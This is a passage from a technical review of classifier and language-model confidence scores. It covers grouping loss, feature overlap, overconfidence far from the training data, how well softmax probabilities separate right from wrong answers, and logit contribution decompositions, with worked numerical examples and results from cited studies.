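The idea grew out of work on weather forecasts and other probability forecasts. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that a broad family of error measures splits into a calibration part and a remainder, the refinement loss. Kull and Flach later split the refinement loss into grouping loss and a part that no predictor could avoid.

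For a long time nobody could measure grouping loss in ordinary classifiers, because it depends on the true probability for each input, and most test images have only one label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound. They take predictions with similar confidence and train a decision tree on half of them. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no splits on the final features to find regions with different accuracy. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. If the regions differ by more than chance would explain, the score has grouping loss.

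The estimate is a lower bound because a region can still mix safe and unsafe predictions. In the invented example, suppose a split put all 200 background cases in one half with 300 of the others. The two halves would have accuracies of 78% and 98%, and the variance between them would be 0.01, a quarter of the true grouping loss. Two corrections prevent overestimates. One allows for chance differences between small regions, and the other for score differences within a confidence bin.

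Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most networks had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Recalibration made the average confidence of one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, correct, but it was still strongly overconfident in one part of feature space and underconfident in another. The images in the two regions seemed to differ in how realistic they were. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but there was no evidence of it on five topics it had been trained on.

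These results matter here because the tree works on the final features, so any difference it finds is in those features but not in the confidence score. Part of that difference may only be between predicted classes, though, as in Liu and colleagues' bird classifier. The near-zero estimate of grouping loss on ordinary photographs is weaker evidence because it is a lower bound, and the true value could be larger.

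Language models have a similar problem with questions about different groups of people. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Their confidence score measured how well repeated answers agreed, so it did not come directly from logits. The score was close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss on birth dates was still only 0.0021, less than a sixth of the calibration loss. Grouping loss is an average over all questions, so it can be small even when the score fails badly for particular groups.

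Researchers who choose the groups in advance, for example by nationality, miss any group they didn't think of. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a small network to find the groups. For each question, the method subtracts the language model's confidence from the outcome (1 or 0). The small network learns to place questions near each other when these differences tend to have the same sign. Averaging the differences over neighbouring questions then shows where the language model is overconfident or underconfident. In an artificial test with three clusters, two had opposite errors that cancelled out in the overall calibration curve. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

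They then tested 12 language models on four benchmarks, giving 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the worst region had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. Other combinations showed mostly uniform overconfidence across regions.

A region could also look worse because its scores are higher and the model is overconfident at high scores. A correction based on the score could fix this ordinary miscalibration. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore compared their method with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that never falls. Isotonic regression improved calibration overall but less consistently inside the regions, and it often made well-calibrated regions worse. Their own correction, which uses the position of the question, reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident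 regions. So the score alone doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern wasn't easy to find in the models' original activations either. Averaging over neighbours in those activations, instead of in the learned arrangement, mostly recovered the general overconfidence.

### Feature overlap

In the cat and dog example, the final features differ, but the last layer produces the same scores for both. The tie can also arise earlier, when the preceding layers turn two different inputs into the same final features, which Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap. Every score computed from those features is then the same for both inputs.

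Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much overlap matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and tested how well it separated images in that dataset from images in the other four. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, where AUROC here is the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. A second score, which estimated how common an image's final features were in the training data, had an average of 0.926. Pearce and colleagues attribute this 4.2-point gain to two weaknesses of softmax: it can assign very high confidence where there were no training data, and it correctly assigns low confidence to some familiar images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect score, to overlap.

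The average of 7.4 points probably overstates the overlap, because any flaw in the second score counts as overlap. Results ranged from 0.5 points for handwritten digits to 17.5 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In another experiment, networks first trained on ImageNet reached almost 1.00 with the second score, which suggests that richer features reduce overlap. But those networks had a different design, and their five datasets, which included satellite images, pets and flowers, were easier to tell apart, since even plain entropy reached 0.995 on them.

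The cases above involve unfamiliar inputs. The equivalent for a familiar class would be a dog whose final features are just like those of a typical cat. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their detector, which compares an input's features with those of its predicted class, cannot catch such errors. An earlier layer might still contain some trace of the dog.

### Shared and misleading cues

Some features are evidence for several classes at once. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) splits an image classifier's logits into contributions from learned concepts and compares pairs of dog breeds. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several important concepts raise both logits, apparently because they respond to hounds or dogs in general, so much of their effect cancels in the difference between the two logits. The same concepts favour the beagle more clearly when the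 alternative is a Rhodesian ridgeback.

Two predictions can have the same logit but not be equally reliable, because classes share cues. A beagle logit of 12 could come from features that only beagles have, or mostly from features that all hounds have. In the second case the foxhound logit is probably high too, which would show up as a small margin between the two logits. Shared cues are a reason to look at the margin instead of a single logit, but they don't by themselves produce ties in MSP.

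A misleading cue, such as an indoor background, can also increase the margin. It raises the cat logit without raising the dog logit, just as a cat's face would. A possible example in text comes from *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026), which describes a model that marks biomarkers, such as tumour receptors, in clinical notes. The model marks "ER" with a probability of 1.0 in a note about breast cancer, where it stands for estrogen receptor, and with a probability of 0.999 in a note about a patient with chest pain, where it stands for emergency room. The obvious explanation is that the model gives too much weight to the letters and too little to the rest of the sentence, but the paper does not split the logits to check.

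*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair from a CIFAR-100 classifier. One image is classified correctly with an MSP of 1.0. The other is misclassified, with the true class ranked 27th, yet its MSP is 0.998. The logits differ far more, with log Σ e^(zⱼ), the negative of the energy score, at 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

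In both pairs, the right prediction has the higher MSP, so a ranking by MSP would put them in the correct order, although a user who sees two numbers close to 1 would trust both. Saturation also makes the gap look smaller than it is. With two serious candidates, a probability of 0.999 means a margin of about 6.9, while a probability that rounds to 1.000 needs a margin of at least 7.6. Because the pairs were chosen as illustrations, they show how little the printed confidence may differ, but not how often the order is wrong.

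The problem is older than today's networks. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) studied random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. One example compares two iris flowers whose predictions appear equally trustworthy. Splitting each prediction into contributions from the flower's measurements showed that one flower had an unusual pattern, with a very low contribution from the third measurement and a high one from the fourth.

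### High confidence far from the training data

A network can also be as confident about an input unlike anything in its training data as about a perfect example of a class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs on unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

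The proof multiplies an input by a larger and larger number. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. Two classes hardly ever have exactly the same linear part in that region of a trained network. When no two do, for almost any starting input, one logit's lead over all the others keeps growing and MSP approaches 1. If the cat logit grows by 0.3 for each unit of scale and the dog logit by 0.2, the margin is about 10 at a scale of 100, for an MSP of 0.99995. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. If the logits are divided by 5, the input reaches the same MSP at a scale of 500.

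The result depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also examined networks whose units respond only to inputs close to stored training examples. When an input is far from all the examples, every unit's output approaches zero, and the probabilities become nearly equal.

Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph can't be multiplied by 500. Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional pictures of the theorem have misled people, because in two dimensions the obvious way to make an unusual input is to enlarge a normal one. Unusual images mostly differ in content, and a deep network tends to respond weakly to content that doesn't resemble its training classes.

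To test this, they trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns of the 2^81 possible. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable features of digits. But random patterns are an easy test, because few of them contain anything the network has learned to detect. An unfamiliar photograph can contain a strong cue by accident, such as the indoor background in image 2. If that cue and the other two features doubled in strength, from (1, 1, 6) to (2, 2, 12), the logits would be 17 and 5 and MSP would be 0.999994.

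### Errors that no internal signal can reveal

Two patients may have identical scans even though only one is ill. A network without random elements computes the same activations for both in every layer, so its internal signals can't be used to distinguish them. If 60% of patients with that scan are ill, "ill" is the best prediction, but it is wrong for the other 40%. This error is irreducible, and the best any method can do with the scan alone is predict "ill" with a confidence of 0.6.

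Besides a poor score and irreducible error, a network's loss can come from information that the early layers receive and later ones lose. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* proves a general rule for splitting the average loss between successive levels of information, which can be applied to the 1,000 cat predictions. Suppose that half of the 200 background cases are sharp photographs and half are blurred, and that the network gets 88% of the sharp ones and 8% of the blurred ones right, for the same 96 right answers as before. Suppose also that the final features are the same for sharp and blurred photographs. The squared error of 0.1056 then has three sources.

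| Source of the loss | Amount | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The score does not separate the face cases from the background cases | 0.0400 | A different score computed from the final features |
| The final features do not separate sharp photographs from blurred ones | 0.0320 | A signal from an earlier layer, or a different network |
| Uncertainty that remains when all these differences are known | 0.0336 | Other information about the input |

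The last row is irreducible only if the photographs contain no information about the chance of error beyond sharpness and the type of evidence. How much error counts as irreducible depends on how finely one describes the inputs. If each photograph has one definite label and we describe it exactly, the prediction for it is either certainly right or certainly wrong, so nothing is irreducible and the whole 0.1056 is grouping loss. But removing all of it would require a perfect classifier, so the total is a poor guide to what an internal signal could achieve. The lower bound of Perez-Lebel and colleagues is more useful because it counts only the differences that a simple tree can find and confirm on new data.

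More input can also turn an irreducible error into an avoidable one. If the clinical model received only the letters "ER", no signal inside it could distinguish estrogen receptors from emergency rooms. The model actually receives the whole sentence, so the information needed to correct the error enters the network.

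## How well scores separate right from wrong answers in practice

A score can be very misleading on some inputs and still rank most errors below most correct answers. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) usually ranks them this way for image classifiers tested on familiar kinds of images. Results for language models are more mixed, partly because a token's probability depends on more than whether the answer is correct.

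### Image classifiers

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on three standard image sets.

| Images | Error rate | AUROC | Average MSP of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Wrong predictions had a high average MSP, but right ones mostly scored higher. On these image sets, AUROC fell as the error rate rose. It also varied among text classifiers, from 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in newspaper text to 0.82 for deciding whether a film review was positive.

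Even when AUROC is high, most low-confidence predictions can be correct, because errors can be rare. Suppose a system flags digits in order of increasing confidence until it has flagged every error. On average over that process, about 48% of the flagged digits are errors, compared with 1.7% if it flagged digits at random.

Researchers have since proposed many more elaborate scores. Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with several of them, including:

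- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and combines the outputs.
- ConfidNet, an extension to the classifier that learns to predict the probability it gives to the true class.
- DeepGamblers, which changes the training loss so that the classifier also learns a score for holding back its answer.

They tested these on ordinary images, images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. Plain MSP performed best overall. Averaging MSP over the dropout runs mostly ranked above the single-run version, but it needs 50 times as many runs and is still a softmax score. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the apparent progress of more complex scores to separate research fields using their own tests and leaving out each other's methods.

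Gogulapati reached a similar result in 2026 with a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 92.9% of the test images right. The classifier was overconfident. On a separate set of 1,000 images, its average MSP was 0.981, which would imply about 19 errors, but it made 76. Gogulapati tested whether the ranking could be improved by measuring the distance between an image's final features and the average final features of correctly classified images in the predicted class. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers, combined the signals.

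| Score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted predictions | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

The MSP row shows that low confidence helps identify errors but doesn't cleanly separate them from right answers. Only 8 of the 708 errors were in the more confident half of the 10,000 test images. But rejecting the 1,000 least confident images would remove 575 right answers along with 425 errors, and 283 errors would remain among the accepted predictions.

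Errors were further from the average features than right answers were, so distance did carry information. But adding it to MSP and entropy lowered AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049, for the choice of test images). Gogulapati suggests an explanation but did not test it. Most MSPs are very close to 1, so after the regression puts all the signals on a common scale, the MSPs of confident predictions differ very little. MSPs of 0.99 and 0.9999 are only 0.13 standard deviations apart, and noise in the distance could easily reverse their order. The error counts fit this explanation, because adding distance worsened results most among the confident predictions.

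The weaker ranking also meant that fewer images could be accepted. Gogulapati used labelled images to set thresholds statistically guaranteed to keep the error rate below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, of which 2.05% were wrong, while the three-signal score accepted 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, the entropy threshold still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on distance or on the three-signal score met the guarantee.

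These results come from a single training run and use a deliberately simple distance that ignores correlations between features. This distance did not help this classifier, but a better measure of the same features might.

### Higher confidence at the same accuracy

MSP ranks errors well only if a given value means about the same thing for every image being compared. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) showed how this can fail. It built on experiments in which people became more confident when an image got both stronger and more variable, even though their accuracy stayed the same. Psychologists often explain this by assuming that people base their confidence on the evidence for their choice and neglect the evidence against it. An ordinary image classifier has no such rule, because its decision and its confidence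 come from the same output.

The researchers trained 25 copies of each of three networks to decide whether striped patterns tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. They then raised what they call stimulus energy in three experiments, choosing levels that kept accuracy near 70%. In two experiments, they raised the contrast, which makes the task easier, together with the noise or the variation in tilt, which makes it harder. In the third, they raised the contrast of both the target pattern and a competing one. Confidence rose with energy for all three networks in all three experiments, and averaged above 0.9 in most cases.

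Shekhar and Rahnev traced the effect to the output layer. At higher energy, the average outputs for the two tilts were further apart, and the outputs for each tilt also varied more. Both changes produce more extreme outputs, but the greater separation raises accuracy while the greater variation lowers it.

An invented example shows how the effects cancel. Suppose a network has one output, positive for clockwise and negative for counterclockwise, and the two tilts are equally common. The outputs follow bell curves with these averages and spreads:

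| | Average output for each tilt | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Confidence at an output of 2 | Share right at an output of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy | 1.05 and −1.05 | 2 | 70% | 0.88 | 74% |
| High energy | 2.1 and −2.1 | 4 | 70% | 0.88 | 63% |

Accuracy depends on the ratio of the average to the standard deviation, which is the same in both rows. But the high-energy outputs are typically twice as large, so the network's confidence is higher. As the last two columns show, an output of 2 gives the same confidence at both energy levels, although the answer is more likely to be wrong at high energy.

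The effect persisted in the real networks after temperature scaling. This makes sense because dividing every output by the same constant shrinks the outputs at both energy levels but leaves one set larger than the other. Scores can rank answers well within a single energy level, but if a test set mixes the levels, wrong answers on high-energy images can rank above right answers on low-energy ones.

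### Multiple-choice answers from a language model

In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) gave DeepSeek-v3.2, a large open model, 12,032 exam-style questions with ten options each. The model got 60.7% right on its first attempt.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.844 | 1.567 |
| Standard deviation of entropy | 0.764 | 0.512 |
| Average top probability | 0.554 | 0.249 |
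| Standard deviation of top probability | 0.350 | 0.207 |

The averages are far apart, but the groups overlap. One standard deviation above the average for right answers is an entropy of 1.61, which is higher than the average for wrong answers. The overlap also appears when Sun divides the answers into confident and uncertain ones by entropy and top probability.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
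|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4,175 | 510 | 89% |
| Uncertain | 3,131 | 4,216 | 43% |

About 11% of the wrong answers counted as confident and 43% of the right answers counted as uncertain. This split between confident and uncertain answers has an AUROC of 0.73 when used as a two-valued score, with ties counted as one half. The full scores could have a higher AUROC, since the split discards all differences within each group.

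Some of the figures look wrong. For right answers, the reported entropy has exactly the same average and standard deviation as the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability, although these are different quantities. First-attempt accuracy was only 14% in history and 16% in law, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but it rose to 75% and 66% when the model got a second attempt at its uncertain answers. The software may have misread many of the first answers, in which case some answers marked wrong were right.

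The second attempts suggest that the score can help decide where to use more computing time. Accuracy on the uncertain questions rose from 43% to 81%, which brought overall accuracy to 84.03%. Asking every question again gave 84.35%, only about 38 more right answers, so a second attempt did little to reduce the confident errors.

Results also varied between models. With a different pair of thresholds, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-v3.2 got about 88% of its confident answers right but only 32% of its uncertain ones. The figures were about 88% and 78% for Qwen3-235B, another large open model, and about 80% and 73% for the smaller Qwen3-30B. Dividing answers into confident and uncertain gave an AUROC of only 0.58 for the larger Qwen model and 0.55 for the smaller one. This test is therefore a weak guide to whether a Qwen answer is wrong.

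### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer then measures how clearly the reasoning points to it, so it can be just as high when the reasoning is wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that the answer only repeats a conclusion the model has already written. When the researchers made the reasoning support the opposite conclusion, the answer changed too, but its probability stayed extremely close to 1.

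The reasoning may contain better signals. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) studied five small models on arithmetic word problems. It first tested self-certainty, an existing score that measures how far each token's probabilities are from an even spread and combines the results into one number. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.73.

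For each answer, they then computed the average uncertainty near the start, middle and end of the reasoning, as well as how steeply and how steadily it fell. A simple classifier trained on these measurements separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81. In right answers, uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly. For one model, the AUROC was already 0.80 after the first 300 tokens.

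The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it learned from examples labelled right or wrong, while self-certainty needs no labels. The new method was also less reliable on a set of logic puzzles, where the same kind of classifier scored from 0.52 to 0.80 and did worse than self-certainty for one model. Still, the arithmetic results show that a single number for the whole text can hide a pattern in the token probabilities.

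### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a language model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. These differ from errors a model makes because it never learned the answer.

The researchers first asked the model each question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted the answer as known only if all six replies were right. They then put the question in a slightly different context. One prompt came from a child who wanted help with a school project, and another described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither prompt gave false information about the answer. Finally, they measured the model's certainty whenever its new reply was wrong.

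They used three measures of certainty:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated equal-sized samples of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions scored above it. Systems that decline to answer when certainty is low would still give these wrong answers.

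Some errors above the threshold are inevitable if the two groups overlap, so the rates alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind of failure. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions caused them under both prompts. In one set of trivia questions, about 28% of those that produced a confident error from the open model Mistral under either prompt did so under both, compared with 5% for equally large random samples of errors. Something about particular questions seems to make confident errors more likely.

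Right answers still had higher certainty than wrong ones overall, so the measures ranked errors better than chance. The results also show why a question can't have a fixed chance of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) similarly distinguishes confabulations, which are errors that occur however one asks, from semantic illusions, which are errors on facts the model gets right when asked in an equivalent way. A good score would have to be lower for the prompt that causes the illusion than for the one that doesn't.

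### Wrong answers when the right one has substantial probability

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined how much probability a model gives to the right answer just before it gets the question wrong. One answer can be written in several ways, so its probability can be split among several first tokens. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", which begin different versions of the name and total 0.49. The model instead produced "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token, at 0.312.

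This example shows that entropy can be high because a model is spreading its probability over different answers or over different ways of writing the same one. A score based on individual tokens can't distinguish these cases. To separate them, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin the right answer. They called an error a commitment failure if this sum was at least 0.2.

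They tested models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, using 3,000 short questions per model.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Errors with a wrong first token despite a sum of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
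| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

Both percentages are shares of wrong answers. The larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were commitment failures. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail to give answers they know.

The last column is stronger evidence for this than the one before it. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model produced a correct first token and then went wrong. For example, when the correct answer was Adam Smith, it produced "Adam" and then "Levine". The model may have given "Adam" a high probability because it was predicting Adam Levine, so that probability doesn't show that the model had the right answer available. Only the remaining failures, in which the first token was already wrong, avoid this problem.

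The researchers compared those failures with right answers whose sum was also at least 0.2. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable token that could begin the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the 128 failures and 0.78 in the 840 right answers. They describe the two groups as having matched support and conclude that the probability was spread over more spellings in the failures.

But the groups are matched only in that both pass the 0.2 threshold, and the right answers could have had much larger sums. The result also follows partly from how these failures are defined. In each one, a wrong token has a higher probability than any token that begins the right answer, so every token that begins the right answer must have a probability below 0.5, a limit that doesn't apply when the model answers correctly.

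The paper also shows that spelling matters less in large models. In the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, a single token had 99% of the right answer's probability in the average failure. The wrong token ranked first because its probability was 1.45 times the right answer's total. Adding up the probabilities of an answer's spellings would correct the cathedral answer, but not failures where the wrong answer has more probability in total.

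The study also tested 500 full-sentence replies from Qwen3.5-9B. The probability of the generated token had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, even at the point where the answer appeared. Many tokens in a sentence are almost certain because of grammar or earlier words, so their probability is a poor guide to whether the facts are correct.

### Token probabilities after further training

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then tune them on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that token probabilities are usually well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after this tuning. It also found that tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

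Yeom and colleagues measured part of this change by comparing tuned models with their pretrained versions. When the first token was wrong despite a sum of at least 0.2, its average probability was close to 0.3 in pretrained models of every size. In tuned models, it rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the higher confidence in wrong tokens. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, while its outputs became more alike.

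Tuning may raise a model's confidence without making its scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because it might only change the scale of the logits, which temperature scaling could undo. Consistent with this, Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of errors on known questions had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the pretrained Mistral, while about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9 in the tuned version. This comparison shows a shift in scale, and the ranking could be unchanged if the certainty of right answers shifted similarly.

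### Why scoring rules reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain why models so often give a wrong answer when they could say "I don't know". They attribute part of the problem to pretraining, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove for a simplified setting that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong.

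These errors can occur without high token probabilities. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong answers when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The variation suggests that no answer had a probability near 1 despite the confident wording, so a score based on probabilities could catch such a guess.

The rest of the explanation concerns how developers evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess that has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

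p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the cut-off is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They applied the safeguard to four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions.

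| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with a penalty of 1, without safeguard | Score with a penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they did this, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. For the test with no penalty, they changed the safeguard to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

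When the models were told the rule but had no safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

This argument is about what a model says, but the same incentive could also affect token probabilities. Suppose three answers have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being right. A model that picks them in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.34 (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), while one that always picks the first earns 0.4. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, even though its chance of being right stays at 0.4. The same happens on an easier question, where the best answer has a 0.9 chance of being right. If training went far enough, the top answers to both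 questions would get nearly the same score. That would damage the ranking as well as the calibration, and changing the temperature could not reliably restore the ranking.

### When a score ranks errors well

Scores separate right from wrong answers best when a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, the inputs resemble its training data, and the probability reflects competition between the answers. The image classifiers tested on ordinary photographs come closest to meeting these conditions, which helps explain why MSP is hard to outperform there. Scores are less reliable when something else also changes the probability, such as the strength of an image, the number of ways to write an answer, or a conclusion the model has already written down.

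Even a good ranking leaves some errors near the top. An additional signal is most useful if it separates right from wrong answers that have similar, high scores. Gogulapati's results show that the signal must do this without misranking the many predictions that the score already ranks correctly.

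## Splitting a class score into units, concepts and input combinations

### What each unit adds

Each final feature is the activation of one unit, so the formula for a logit already splits it into one amount per unit plus a constant:

zₖ = Σ Wₖⱼ fⱼ + bₖ

The contribution of unit j to class k is Wₖⱼ fⱼ, its weight times its activation. Setting a unit to zero changes the logit by exactly that unit's contribution. Subtracting the logit of a rival class r splits the margin in the same way:

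zₖ − zᵣ = Σ (Wₖⱼ − Wᵣⱼ) fⱼ + (bₖ − bᵣ)

Suppose a dog classifier has three final features, which respond to a hound's head, long legs and a small body. A photograph gives them the values 4, 1 and 2. The weights used for this table are invented.

| | Hound's head | Long legs | Small body | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle logit | 8 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Foxhound logit | 8 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 8 |
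| Beagle's margin over foxhound | 0 | −2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |

A unit's effect on a decision depends on which classes are being compared. The head unit contributes 8 of the beagle logit's 10 but nothing to the margin, because it adds the same amount to the other logit. If its activation doubled, both logits would rise by 8, and "beagle" would still lead by 2. If there were also a cat class with no weight on hounds' heads, the unit would add 8 to the beagle's margin over "cat".

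Two images with the same margin can have very different contributions, as the cat and dog example showed, so the contributions contain more information than the score. But they contain no more information than the final features, because for a fixed class each contribution is a feature multiplied by a weight that is the same for every image. A linear error detector that puts a weight of 1 on the small body's contribution to "beagle" does the same as one that puts a weight of 1.5 on the feature. If a class has a weight of zero on some feature, that feature disappears from the contributions, even if it is a sign of errors.

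The constants change with the predicted class, so contributions can still help a simple detector. One set of detector weights on the contributions amounts to a different set of feature weights for each class. A more flexible detector could learn the same weighting from the features, because they determine the predicted class. Rescaling also changes the distances between images, which would affect a detector like Gogulapati's. Both effects concern how well a detector uses the information it has. The main benefit of contributions is that people can interpret them if they know what each unit responds to.

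### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Contributions can be positive or negative, and the margin is only their sum. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) showed how to keep positive and negative contributions separate in any classifier that ends with a weighted sum and softmax. The method uses Dempster-Shafer theory, in which weak evidence can leave part of one's belief unassigned instead of dividing it all among the possible answers.

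With two classes, feature j provides evidence

wⱼ = βⱼ fⱼ + αⱼ

where βⱼ is the feature's weight in the margin and αⱼ is its share of the constant. A positive value is evidence for the first class and a negative value is evidence for the second. Adding up the positive and negative values separately gives two totals, w⁺ and w⁻. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(w⁻ − w⁺)), which is the ordinary softmax probability and depends only on the difference between the totals.

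Evidence of strength w assigns a share 1 − e^(−w) of belief to its class and leaves e^(−w) unassigned. To combine evidence for both classes, one multiplies the shares, discards the part where they contradict each other, and rescales the rest to sum to one. The table applies this to four invented patients who each had two tests for an illness.

| Patient | Evidence from the tests | Probability of illness | Belief in "ill" | Belief in "healthy" | Unassigned | Discarded as contradictory |
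|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 and −4 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.964 |
| C | 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.865 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| D | 5 and −3 | 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.944 |

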